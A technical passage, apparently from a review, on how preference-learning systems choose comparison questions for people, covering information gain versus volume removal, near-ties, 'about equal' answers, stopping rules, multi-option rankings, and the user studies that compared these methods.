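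Exact ties between scores are rare in practice, but a small imbalance can make both of these scores rank the useless question higher. Suppose the learner gives a 60% probability to the value of w that favours A in the strongly contested comparison. The predicted-answer entropy of that comparison falls to 0.97 bits and its volume removal to 0.48, so the known near-tie now scores higher on both. An answer to the contested comparison would still give 0.84 bits of information about w.

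The variance of p is zero for both known comparisons and much higher for the strongly contested comparison than for the weakly contested one. EIG ranks them in the same order. The D-optimal gain does too if the learner uses the average w as its best estimate, with 0 bits for both known comparisons, 1.16 bits for the strongly contested one and 0.04 bits for the weakly contested one.

None of the four scores ranks the known clear-cut comparison first, but some other rules favour such comparisons. Houlsby and colleagues' 2011 tests included a method that directly minimised the expected error on the data. It usually did very badly because it picked only "safe" points. Shen and colleagues describe a simple rule that carries a similar risk, which is to pick the pair with the largest estimated reward gap.

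### When a predictable answer is worth more

The same distinction matters when the learner's uncertainty about the gap follows a bell curve. The mean shows which option the learner expects the person to prefer, and the standard deviation shows how unsure the learner is about the size of the gap. An answer is unpredictable if the mean is near zero, but informative only if the standard deviation is large enough.

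Under the probit model, a pair whose gap has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 has an EIG of 0.56 bits, even though the learner is 74% sure of the answer. A pair whose gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an EIG of only 0.10 bits. The learner can't predict the second answer at all, so the predicted-answer entropy is 1 bit, but the gap is small under nearly every plausible w, so 0.90 bits of that entropy is expected answer noise.

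The pair with the larger standard deviation can have a mean gap far from zero and still have the higher EIG. With a standard deviation of 3, the EIG is still 0.10 bits at a mean gap of 6.5, where the learner is 98% sure that the person will choose A. The answer will probably be A, which would teach the learner very little, but B would teach it a lot.

### Why near-ties pay later on

Closeness to a tie matters more once the learner has a precise estimate of w. When the posterior for the gap is narrow, EIG and the D-optimal gain are both about ½ × β² × p(1 − p) × variance of the gap, in nats, with p computed at the best estimate of w. If two pairs have the same gap variance, the one with p closer to ½ therefore scores higher on both.

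The preference for near-ties is fairly weak at first. With β = 1 and a standard deviation of 3, a pair with a mean gap of 0 gives only four times as much information as a pair with a mean gap of 6. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it gives about a hundred times as much, because the second pair's true gap is then very unlikely to be far from 6.

Suppose the plate-carrying robot treats every ideal speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely and asks its owner to compare 0 with 10. The reward gap is twice the difference between the owner's ideal speed and 5, so it ranges from −10 to 10. Most owners would find the choice easy, and the answer gives 0.76 bits of information.

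Now suppose the robot has narrowed the ideal speed to between 4.5 and 5.5. The gap between 0 and 10 is now at most 1 in either direction, so even the owners with the strongest preferences would pick the better option only 73% of the time. The same question now gives less than 0.06 bits, and no other pair of speeds would give more. The robot would learn nothing from an easier question, such as 2 against 4, because 4 is better by the same gap of 2 for every remaining ideal.

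At this stage, a comparison can be contested only if the person is close to indifferent. A learner that uses EIG will therefore tend to ask easy questions early and harder ones later. Simulations by Bıyık and colleagues fit this pattern. Simulated people gave fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by EIG than to those chosen by volume removal, and the difference was largest among the early questions.

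### The 92% result

A narrow posterior does not always make a near-tie the best question, because changing the options can also change the variance of the gap. The simplest example has a single feature with an unknown weight w. A robot may know that its owner wants the coffee kept away from the laptop, for instance, but not how strongly. Let x be the difference in distance between the two motions, which the robot can set freely. The best x follows in four steps:

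1. The reward gap is w × x. If the posterior for w has mean m and a small standard deviation s, the variance of the gap is x²s².
2. Let t = β × m × x, which is β times the gap at the best estimate of w. The approximation for a narrow posterior becomes EIG ≈ ½ × (s/m)² × t²p(1 − p) nats.
3. The robot can't change s or m, so it needs the t that maximises t²p(1 − p). Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives 2/t + 1 − 2p = 0, or t(2p − 1) = 2.
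4. Since p = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the solution is t ≈ 2.40, which makes p about 0.917.

The best question is therefore one that the owner answers in the expected way about 92% of the time. This table shows how much information other values of t give, relative to the best:

| β × gap | Chance of the expected answer | Information relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
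| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20% |

With one feature, the robot can create a near-tie only by making the options almost the same. If the distances to the laptop are nearly equal, the owner will choose almost at random, however much they care about the laptop. If the distances are very different, the owner will almost certainly choose the larger distance. The optimum lies between these extremes, and any value of t from about 1.7 to 3.3 gives at least 85% of the maximum.

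The calculation assumes the robot already knows roughly how large w is. If it doesn't know whether the owner wants the coffee nearer to the laptop or farther away, it should start with as large a difference as possible.

Transport researchers reached the same number by a different method. They estimate how travellers value time and money by asking them to choose between hypothetical journeys. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues found that the variance of the estimated weights is lowest when the two options have probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083. They cite work from 1981 by Gunn, who had also concluded that choices close to 50–50 were undesirable, although the usual advice in their field was to ask about marginal choices because these answers were thought to carry the most information. In a survey on parking, their design outperformed a standard one.

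They also report that after n answers, a weight can be at most about 0.66 × √n times its standard error. A hundred ideal questions would leave a standard error of at least 15% of the weight. They had no formal proof of this limit for several weights, but with one weight it follows from the maximum of t²p(1 − p), which is 0.44.

The 92% result applies to the size of a weight, which determines how reliably a person chooses the option with more of that feature. A forecaster needs this size to predict what share of travellers will choose a toll road. Finding the best option requires only the ratios between weights, because doubling all the weights leaves the best option unchanged.

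Near-ties are useful for learning ratios. In one of the questions in Toner and colleagues' paper, a traveller can save 10 minutes for 15 pence, so anyone who values time at exactly 1.5 pence per minute is indifferent. Saving 100 minutes for 150 pence has the same point of indifference, but someone who values time at 1.6 pence per minute would gain 10 pence from it, compared with 1 penny from the first offer. The second offer is therefore a much better test of whether the value of time is above or below 1.5 pence per minute. Toner and colleagues note that the variance of an estimated ratio has a theoretical minimum of zero, so unlike the variance of a single weight, it does not lead to an ideal probability.

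The best near-tie for learning the weights is therefore one in which large differences cancel out. Two journeys with almost the same time and price would also be nearly tied, but the choice between them would provide little information about either weight.

### Locating a point of indifference

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) makes the strongest case for near-ties. The learner in the paper watches someone make decisions and cannot ask questions. In the main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack, knowing the probability q that each patient is having one. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c. The learner knows q for every patient and has to infer c.

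The expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating a patient and (1 − c)q from not treating. The reward gap in favour of treatment is the second minus the first, or q − c. A doctor who makes no errors therefore treats every patient whose q is at least c. From this doctor's decisions, we can infer that c is at most the q of each treated patient and above the q of each untreated patient.

The learner finds the threshold c faster when it sees more patients near it. Let p_c be the probability density of q around c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the learner can find c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after ln(2/δ)/(p_c × ε) decisions. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, finding c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 370 decisions. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes about 3,700. They also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant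 factor.

If q is always 0 or 1, the learner can never find c, because every doctor treats patients who are certainly having a heart attack and sends home those who certainly aren't, whatever the doctor's value of c. These decisions are all known clear-cut comparisons.

Similar results hold for some doctors who decide badly, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner is told which evidence the doctor ignores, it needs about as many decisions as before. Otherwise, the number of decisions guaranteed to be enough grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof requires an extra assumption.

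This seems to contradict the case for easy questions in Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 paper, and Laidlaw and Russell discuss the conflict. They accept that decisions close to the threshold are probably the hardest for people. But a learner that never observes such decisions cannot determine the preference exactly, so they conclude there is a trade-off between how easy a decision is and how well it identifies the person's preferences.

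EIG selects much the same comparisons in this problem. A learner that could choose the patients and knew that the doctor never erred would start with q = 0.5, which is contested as long as c could be on either side of it. Each answer would halve the range of possible values, so six answers would locate c to within 0.01. Later questions would be close to the doctor's point of indifference because only those would still be contested.

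Adding Bradley–Terry errors does not change the best question once the posterior is narrow. The gap is q − c, so its variance equals the variance of c whichever patient the learner picks. The patient affects only the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when q matches the best estimate of c. The 92% result does not apply here because moving away from a tie increases the variance of the gap in the laptop example but not in the doctor example.

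Whether the last few hard questions are worth asking depends on the purpose. An error of 0.01 in c affects only decisions within 0.01 of indifference, where a wrong choice loses at most 0.01 in expectation. A robot that only needs to act well can usually stop asking earlier. Laidlaw and Russell have other uses in mind, such as checking whether doctors weigh the two kinds of mistake as their guidelines recommend, and these may require a precise value of c.

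### Differences that people overlook

People can also split 50–50 on two options that are far from equal. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, one chatbot answer may be fluent but subtly misleading, and a hurried reader may not notice. The true reward gap is the one the reader would judge there to be after careful thought.

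In Xing's model, each comparison has its own β, which reflects how much attention the person pays to the relevant difference. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 and finds a strongly contested comparison with gaps of ±4, so it expects the answer to give 0.87 bits. If the difference is hard to notice and the true β is 0.05, the person will pick the better option only 55% of the time, so the answer can give only 0.007 bits. The learner will also misread the answers, as it does whenever it greatly overestimates β.

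Xing proves that the number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows as 1/(β × gap)², where β is the person's attention, so halving β quadruples the number of answers needed. Choosing comparisons cleverly can't make up for this unless it changes how attentive people are.

If the answers to a hidden comparison keep splitting evenly, a learner with the standard model will eventually conclude that it is a near-tie and stop asking about it. That would be a mistake, because subtle flaws often matter most. The learner can't tell a small gap from a lack of attention using the answers alone, but other signals might help. In a dataset of perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times contained information about the size of the gap that single answers did not.

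### Nearest ties against plain sorting

A simple way to look for near-ties is to estimate every option's reward and ask about the two options with the closest estimates. Maystre and Grossglauser (2017), in *Just Sort It!*, compared this rule with EIG, with a similar score based on KL divergence, and with random pairs. They also tested a method that uses no score. It sorts the items repeatedly with a standard algorithm until the comparison budget runs out, then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers to estimate the ranking.

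One of the algorithms they used was Quicksort, which picks an item at random, compares every other item with it, and splits the items into a better and a worse group. It then repeats this within each group. The early comparisons are between items from all over the ranking, while the later ones are mostly between items of similar quality. Quicksort thus shifts towards comparing near-ties, much as EIG does, but without calculating a score. It also compares each pair at most once per run, so it can't keep repeating a comparison between two tied items.

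They measured each ranking's error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position. The results depended on the data:

- **Simulated items.** With 200 items whose rewards were spread evenly at random, EIG and the KL score did best. Picking the nearest tie was almost as good and sorting was slightly worse. All of them clearly beat random pairs.
- **Sushi.** This test used real preferences from 5,000 people over 100 kinds of sushi. After about 1,000 comparisons, sorting did as well as EIG. Picking the nearest tie got progressively worse relative to the others, because it concentrated on a small set of pairs that were hard to tell apart.
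- **Animated images.** The task was to rank 6,120 images by how well they expressed happiness, with simulated answers based on real votes. EIG was too slow to run. After a million comparisons, the error with random pairs was 14% larger than with Quicksort and 23% larger than with Mergesort, another sorting algorithm. A cheap version of the nearest-tie rule, which compared each image with its neighbours in the current ranking, had more than five times the error of random pairs.

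The sushi result is what we would expect from the two meanings of "near-tie". The nearest-tie rule uses a single estimate of each reward, so it can't distinguish between them. Suppose two kinds of sushi are equally popular and the learner's prior for the gap between their rewards has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With β = 1, the first answer gives 0.14 bits. After 100 answers that split evenly, the next one gives only 0.007 bits, so a learner using EIG would have switched to other pairs long before. The nearest-tie rule still ranks this pair first because the estimated gap is still zero.

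The simulated items may have hidden this weakness because the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the team reported each method with the settings that worked best in hindsight. They note that such tuning can make a drastic difference, especially for the nearest-tie rule, whereas sorting has no settings to tune.

Sorting was also far faster. With 1,000 items, choosing one pair took about 40 seconds with EIG, half a second with the nearest-tie rule and less than a hundred-thousandth of a second with sorting. With 10,000 items, the team stopped the EIG calculation after more than 10 hours. Most of this time went into updating the posterior rather than computing the scores.

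Every item in these tests had its own reward, so the learner could not use features to generalise from one item to another. A robot with four feature weights has a much smaller posterior to update, and each answer affects its predictions for every pair of motions. Sorting does not use features, so its strong results here may not carry over to problems like the robot's.

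## Are the chosen questions easier for people?

EIG gives a lower score to comparisons that the person would answer erratically, so a learner that uses it should avoid questions that people find hard. In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues made this their main argument for using EIG on robots, and they tested it on simulated people and then on real ones.

### Mistakes in simulation

The simulations covered four tasks: driving near another car, tossing an object into a basket, reaching for an object past an obstacle, and controlling an abstract system with six state variables. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random sets of reward weights, and a simulated person with each set answered questions according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The learner chose every question from a list of 500,000 random pairs, using either EIG or volume removal, which considers only how unpredictable the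 answer is.

To track progress, they drew 100 values of w from the posterior and averaged the cosine of the angle between each one and the true w. This alignment score is 1 when every sampled w points in the same direction as the true w. It ignores the length of w, which doesn't affect how the robot ranks its options. Alignment rose faster with EIG than with volume removal in all four tasks. EIG also did better in the three tasks that the team repeated with a search over all possible motions instead of the fixed list.

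Simulated people made fewer mistakes with EIG too. This table gives the average number of times that a person chose the option with the lower reward, with and without a third answer, "about equal":

| Task | EIG, two answers | Volume removal, two answers | EIG, three answers | Volume removal, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
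| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Reaching | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

When simulated people had to pick one of the two options, EIG reduced mistakes by roughly a third to a half. But their errors exactly followed the model of human error that EIG uses, so these results show what EIG can do when that model is correct. Bıyık and colleagues also noted that EIG was only slightly better than random questions on this measure, a remark they left out of the longer 2020 journal version.

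### Ratings from people

Fifteen people compared motions in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve compared motions of a real Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage them to answer consistently. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from EIG and 15 from volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method produced each one.

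After each question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose, and said whether they could tell the two motions apart. At the end, those in the simulations compared two final motions, one optimised for the reward the robot had learned through EIG and the other for the reward learned through volume removal. The p-values below give the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equal.

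| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing | EIG easier (p < 0.005) | EIG easier (p < 0.005) | EIG easier (p < 0.005) |
| Pairs that people couldn't tell apart | Fewer with EIG (p < 0.05) | Fewer with EIG (p < 0.005) | No significant difference |
| Final motion | EIG preferred (p < 0.05) | EIG preferred (p < 0.05) | Not tested |

This is good evidence that people find EIG's questions easier than those from volume removal. However, volume removal is a weak baseline for ease, because a question with two identical options maximises its score. The studies had no group with random questions and relied on people's own ratings of ease. Bıyık and colleagues did not report response times or whether people would give the same answer twice.

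The 2020 journal version repeats these results and adds a study in which 15 people taught a Fetch robot in two ways. In one, they demonstrated the task five times by steering the robot from a keyboard. In the other, they demonstrated it once and then answered 15 questions. Bıyık and colleagues found that people preferred the second method and thought it produced the better robot, but did not rate it as significantly easier (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about the 45-second wait for each question, and one found the purpose of the questions hard to see. The robot chose its questions by volume removal, so the study doesn't test EIG, but it suggests that the effort of teaching a robot depends on more than how easy each choice is.

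Demonstrations can also reduce the number of questions. In simulations with volume removal, one demonstration and 10 questions worked as well as 20 to 35 questions alone. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the demonstrations should come first, so that the robot can ask about whatever they leave unclear. Their proof that this order gives at least as much information is sound for a single question. For several questions, it assumes that those chosen greedily after the demonstrations give at least as much information in total as those the robot would have chosen without them, which greedy selection does not guarantee. In simulations with EIG, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

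### Letting people answer "about equal"

A person who sees no real difference between two options has to guess if the robot insists on a choice. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested a third answer, "about equal". Their model adds a number δ, the smallest difference that the person can perceive. With β = 1, the probabilities are

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − gap))

chance of choosing B = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + gap))

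chance of "about equal" = (exp(2δ) − 1) × chance of choosing A × chance of choosing B

These formulas describe someone who perceives the reward gap with a random error. The person picks A if the perceived gap is above δ, picks B if it is below −δ, and otherwise answers "about equal". At δ = 0 the third answer disappears and the Bradley–Terry model remains. With δ = 1, the value in the main simulations, the model gives these probabilities:

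| Reward gap (A minus B) | A | "About equal" | B | B if there are only two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The third answer, "about equal," can also be informative. Suppose the learner thinks A is equally likely to be 4 better than B or exactly as good. A two-way answer gives 0.26 bits about which is true, and a three-way answer gives 0.41 bits, because people are much more likely to answer "about equal" if the options are tied.

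Bıyık and colleagues point out that the third answer stops identical options from maximising volume removal. With three possible answers, the score reaches its maximum of 0.667 when the learner expects all three with equal probability. Two identical options have answer probabilities of 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27 and score 0.642. A pair with equally likely gaps of +1 and −1 now scores higher, at 0.663.

This fix is unreliable, though. A strongly contested pair with gaps of ±4 scores only 0.538, well below a pair of identical options, even though its answer would give 0.90 bits of information and theirs would give none. And if δ is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), all three answers are equally likely for identical options, so they reach the maximum score again.

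In the simulations, adding "about equal" as a third answer more than halved the number of mistakes in every task, for both scores. Some of this drop came from people declining to guess. They answered "about equal" between 6 and 9 times on average with EIG, and about 11 times with volume removal. Both scores also learned faster with the third answer, and EIG remained the faster of the two. To find out why the third answer helped, the team ran a version that discarded every "about equal" answer. Learning slowed in three of the four tasks, so the answer provided useful information as well as preventing mistakes.

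The learner doesn't need to be given δ in advance. In another test, each simulated person had a different δ between 0 and 2, and the learner estimated it along with w. It learned more slowly than a learner that was given δ, but faster than one that allowed only two answers. The studies with real people offered only two answers, so they don't show how people would use a third answer.

### Deciding when to stop

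Even easy questions take time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's EIG. The robot asks the question with the highest result, or stops if that result is negative. If the penalty were 0.1 bits for every question, the plate-carrying robot could ask about 3 against 7 metres per second, which gives 0.58 bits, but not about 4.9 against 5.1, which gives 0.005.

They offer a proof that this is the best time to stop:

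1. Suppose that every available question costs more than the information it would give now.
2. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a later question adds at most as much information as it would give now.
3. Every further question therefore costs more than it adds, and so does any series of them.

The second step can fail if the robot chooses later questions based on earlier answers, which is also why the guarantee for greedy questioning fails. In the earlier lopsided example, the learner gives a probability of 0.9 to one of two values of w, and a comparison has an EIG of 0.383 bits. If each question has a cost of 0.39 bits, the robot stops under the rule. Suppose it instead asks once, and asks again only if it gets the unexpected answer. The first question loses 0.007 bits on average after its cost. The unexpected answer has an 11% chance of occurring, and a second question then has an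 EIG of 0.491 bits, which is 0.101 more than its cost. Overall, the plan gains about 0.005 bits on average after costs.

Bıyık and colleagues dropped the greedy guarantee in 2020 but kept the stopping theorem. The loss in this example is tiny, so the rule may still work well in practice.

A more serious difficulty is that the subtraction needs information and effort to be on the same scale, and nobody knows how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated people to choose a cost at which the robot would stop once its alignment score had levelled off. With 100 new simulated people, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This shows that the rule can be tuned to stop when learning slows, but they based the cost on the learning curve, not on anyone's effort.

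The penalty for asking can also differ between questions. In one version, a question had a lower penalty if the two motions differed much more in one feature than in any other, on the theory that people would find it easier to interpret. The team tested this only on simulated people, who are never confused about what a question means.

### Questions that mislead people

A robot could also let its owner decide when to stop, but the owner must then judge how much the robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, argue that people judge this from the robot's questions, and that EIG's questions can mislead them. Their example is a robot that has already learned to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To get a clear answer about height, it might ask the owner to choose between a low motion that stacks the dishes and a high one that never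 comes down to stack them. A person watching would think the robot still hadn't learned about stacking.

They therefore add a second term to EIG to reward questions that help the person work out what the robot has learned. The term comes from a model in which people assume that a robot is sure of whatever stays the same across its recent questions and unsure of whatever varies.

Ten people taught a Fetch robot three tasks with each version, answering eight questions per task. They rated the questions from the combined score as easier to answer than those from EIG alone (p < 0.01), but their ratings of how well the robot had learned the task did not differ significantly. How easy a question is to answer therefore depends partly on whether people understand why the robot is asking it, which the choice model behind EIG leaves out.

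In a follow-up, ten other people could stop teaching the robot whenever they thought it was ready, up to a limit of twelve questions. The robot had usually learned the task after two to four questions. With the combined score, people stopped after about six, but with EIG alone they never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. Both studies were small, but eight or so unnecessary questions would cancel most of what a learner saves by choosing its questions well.

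### Are they easier than random questions?

Habibian and colleagues also compared EIG with random questions, using simulated people whose "I don't know" answers followed the same formula as "about equal" answers. Random questions stayed fairly easy throughout, while EIG's questions became harder as the robot learned, which the theory predicts for a narrowing posterior. But the robot learned much faster with EIG than with random questions.

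In the dot-counting experiment by Pfeiffer and colleagues, real people also made more mistakes on pairs chosen by an information score than on random pairs. So the evidence that EIG chooses easy questions mostly shows that its questions are easier than those chosen by volume removal, especially early on.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that how easy the chosen questions are also depends on the assumed model of human error. A learner that assumed a fixed error rate, or overestimated β, would ask about options that are too similar. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that designers who want easier questions give extra weight to the expected answer noise, but they didn't test this.

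People's confidence in each answer would be a more direct measure of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues recorded it in their 2026 vibration study, but they did not include randomly chosen questions for comparison.

### When preferences are unstable

People may answer a question differently a week later even if they find it easy. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, consider this problem for moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They cite a study in which people made 60 such choices in each of ten daily sessions. Six of the choices came up in every session, and on some of these, people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time. They were less consistent on choices they found difficult. Many also seemed to weigh facts about the patients differently from one session to the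 next.

Keswani and colleagues then simulated people with these problems. They compared random questions with BALD and with a rule that picks the pair closest to a tie under the current best estimate. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers measured how well the learner predicted that person's answers to 1,000 new ones. All the methods used the same kind of classifier to make predictions, so they differed only in which questions they asked.

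The results depended on what went wrong:

- **A change of mind.** Each person switched to new weights partway through. With five features, BALD usually recovered and overtook random questions again. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, it often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse.
- **The wrong kind of reward.** The learner assumed a linear reward, but people used if-then rules, combinations of features, or facts that the learner couldn't see. The further people's rewards were from the learner's assumption, the smaller the advantage of choosing questions. When people used if-then rules and there were few features, BALD did no better than random questions.
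- **Errors in answering.** People's weights stayed fixed, but a random error affected each choice. BALD beat random questions even when the errors were large, while the nearest-tie rule lost its advantage.
- **Wavering weights.** People's weights varied randomly from one question to the next. BALD did about as well as random questions in most cases.

The last two results differ because only one kind of noise grows in proportion to the differences between the patients. When the noise comes from errors in answering, people are more reliable if the patients are very different, as BALD assumes. When it comes from wavering weights, doubling every difference between the patients doubles both the reward gap and its random part, so the answer is no more reliable. BALD then overestimates the information gained from comparing very different patients.

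A change of mind also hurts BALD because BALD chooses questions to fill the gaps left by earlier answers. When those answers no longer apply, the questions it chose were about the wrong things. Random questions don't depend on earlier answers, although the learner's predictions still do.

These simulations don't show how often real people behave in each of these ways, or whether EIG's questions make them less consistent. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a learner could ignore the first few answers or give more weight to recent ones, but the designer would need to know beforehand that people's preferences were likely to shift.

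## What is gained by offering several options at once?

The answer to a two-way comparison gives at most one bit on average, however well the learner chooses the pair. Allowing the answer "about equal" raises this limit to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A learner can raise it further by showing more options and asking the person to pick the best one or rank them all.

### Picking the best and ranking

When a person picks the best of K options, the softmax makes the probability of each answer proportional to exp(β × the option's reward). The usual model for rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of these choices. The person picks the best of all K options, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the person picks A first with probability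 0.67 and then B over C with probability 0.73, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.49. With two options there is only one choice, and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that people choose the last places as carefully as the first.

When a query offers K options, the answer is either a choice of one option or one of K! rankings. EIG is still the entropy of the predicted answer minus the expected entropy from answer noise. Entropy is highest when all answers are equally likely, so a choice can give at most log₂ K bits and a ranking at most log₂(K!) bits.

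| Options shown (K) | Most bits from picking the best | Most bits from ranking all | Possible rankings | Sets of this size among 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2.58 | 6 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.58 | 24 | 3.9 million |
| 5 | 2.32 | 6.91 | 120 | 75 million |
| 10 | 3.32 | 21.79 | 3.6 million | 17 trillion |

These limits grow more slowly than the number of pairs that the answer settles. Picking the best of five options shows how the winner compares with the other four, but gives at most 0.58 bits per pair. Ranking five options settles ten pairs and gives at most 0.69 bits per pair, because the results for some pairs follow from others. For example, if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C.

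*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports simulations that fit these limits. In a driving task and a spacecraft-landing task, a learner that asked 25 questions did better with rankings than with best-of-K choices. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five, and their limits are close, at 2.58 and 2.32 bits.

### Three options and three hypotheses

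Suppose the learner has three options and three equally likely values of w. For each value, a different option is best by 4 and the other two are tied. The table compares the information, in bits, from one pair, from two pairs asked in turn (A against B, then the winner against C), and from picking the best of three.

| β | One pair | Two pairs in turn | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
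| 1 | 0.58 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

At β = 10 people almost never err, so the three-way answer reveals which w is true and gives the full 1.58 bits. At β = 1 the person picks the best option 96.5% of the time and each of the others 1.8% of the time. This noise removes 0.26 bits, leaving 1.33. At β = 0.1 the person picks the best option only 43% of the time, so the answer gives little information.

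A best-of-three question gives 2.3 times as much information as a single pair at β = 1, but only 1.5 times as much at β = 0.1. A three-way answer settles two pairs, so we can also divide its information by two. The result is 0.66 bits per pair at β = 1, compared with 0.58 for a pair asked alone, and 0.014 bits at β = 0.1, compared with 0.019. The larger question never gives more information than two pairs asked in turn, and it gives much less when people's answers are very noisy. Its advantage is that the person answers once instead of twice.

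A full ranking hardly helps in this example, because the losing options are tied and the learner had only 1.58 bits to learn. At β = 1 it gives 1.36 bits. Rankings are more useful when the order of the losers matters. Suppose there are six equally likely values of w, one for each possible order, and neighbouring options differ in reward by 4. With β = 1, a pair then gives 0.91 bits, best of three gives 1.45 and a ranking gives 2.32. Asking about all three pairs separately would give 2.33 bits, so the ranking again replaces several questions without giving more information than they would.

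An extra option can also make a best-of-K question much less informative. If the gap between two options is equally likely to be +4 or −4, comparing them gives 0.87 bits. If the learner adds a third option that it knows to be 4 better than whichever of the two the person prefers, the person will pick the new option 98% of the time, and the question gives only 0.016 bits. A ranking avoids this problem because the person still has to put the other two in order. Under the Plackett–Luce model, A comes before B in a longer ranking as often as A beats B in a direct comparison. Adding options to a ranking therefore never reduces the information it gives, and a learner that sets K by EIG alone will always ask for the longest ranking it is allowed.

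### Searching through the sets

The learner also has many more questions to consider, since 100 options form about 75 million sets of five. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this search by building each set greedily. It starts with the item that has the highest information score, then repeatedly adds the item that raises the score most until the set is large enough. A preference learner would have to start from the best pair, since one option alone offers no choice. With 100 options, finding that pair and extending it to a set of five would take about 5,200 scores. The result may not be the best set of five, because that set may not contain the best pair.

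*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) uses D-optimal design instead of EIG to choose K-way comparisons under the Plackett–Luce model. The number of possible sets is again very large, so the method searches only a random sample of them at each step.

The number of possible answers also grows, reaching 120 for a ranking of five options. With the answer form of EIG, the learner can still score every set from one list of sampled values of w, without computing a hypothetical posterior for each possible ranking. But it has to calculate the probability of each ranking under each sample, and it needs more samples than it would for pairs. With M independent samples and n possible answers, the estimated score can be too low by up to about 0.72 × (n − 1)/M bits. With 1,000 samples, that is less than 0.001 bits for a pair but as much as 0.09 bits for a ranking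 of five.

### When a third option does not help

Pallone and colleagues compared two-way and three-way questions by simulating people choosing between physics papers. The simulated people's error rate did not depend on the size of the reward gap between options. In the low-noise runs, they gave their true favourite 70% of the time and otherwise picked at random from the options shown. A two-way answer can then give at most 0.39 bits and a three-way answer 0.66, so three options should be better, and the entropy of w did fall faster with three.

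They also measured how often the learner wrongly predicted which of two randomly chosen papers a person would prefer. On this measure, three options beat two when noise was low and the learner began with little prior information. Otherwise, pairs did better. With high noise, three-way questions taught the learner nothing about people's preferences, whether it chose them to reduce entropy or to reduce its prediction errors directly.

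The failure is surprising because the assumed errors favoured larger questions. The share of random answers stayed the same however many options people saw, whereas real people may well become less reliable as the list grows. Pallone and colleagues describe the three-way strategies as aggressive but don't explain the failure further. They prove that prediction errors can't fall far unless the entropy of w falls, but a fall in entropy doesn't guarantee better predictions. They conclude that a learner should not use entropy to decide how many options to show, and that pairs are more reliable.

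They also find that an added option should never be used if the distribution of answers people give when it is their true favourite is a mixture of the answer distributions for the other options. In that case, the best possible question gives the added option no chance of being the favourite, which amounts to leaving it out.

For example, suppose that people who prefer A answer A 90% of the time and B otherwise, and people who prefer B do the reverse. People who prefer C overlook it and pick A or B with equal probability, so their answers have the same distribution as those of an equal mixture of the other two groups. If each option is equally likely to be the favourite, the predicted-answer entropy is 1 bit and the average noise is 0.65 bits, so the answer gives 0.35 bits. If the options are instead chosen so that only A or B can be the favourite, with equal probability, the predicted answers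 don't change, but the noise falls to 0.47 bits, so the answer gives 0.53 bits. The general proof likewise moves the added option's probability to the others in the proportions of the mixture, which leaves the first term of EIG (the predicted-answer entropy) unchanged and lowers the second (the average noise).

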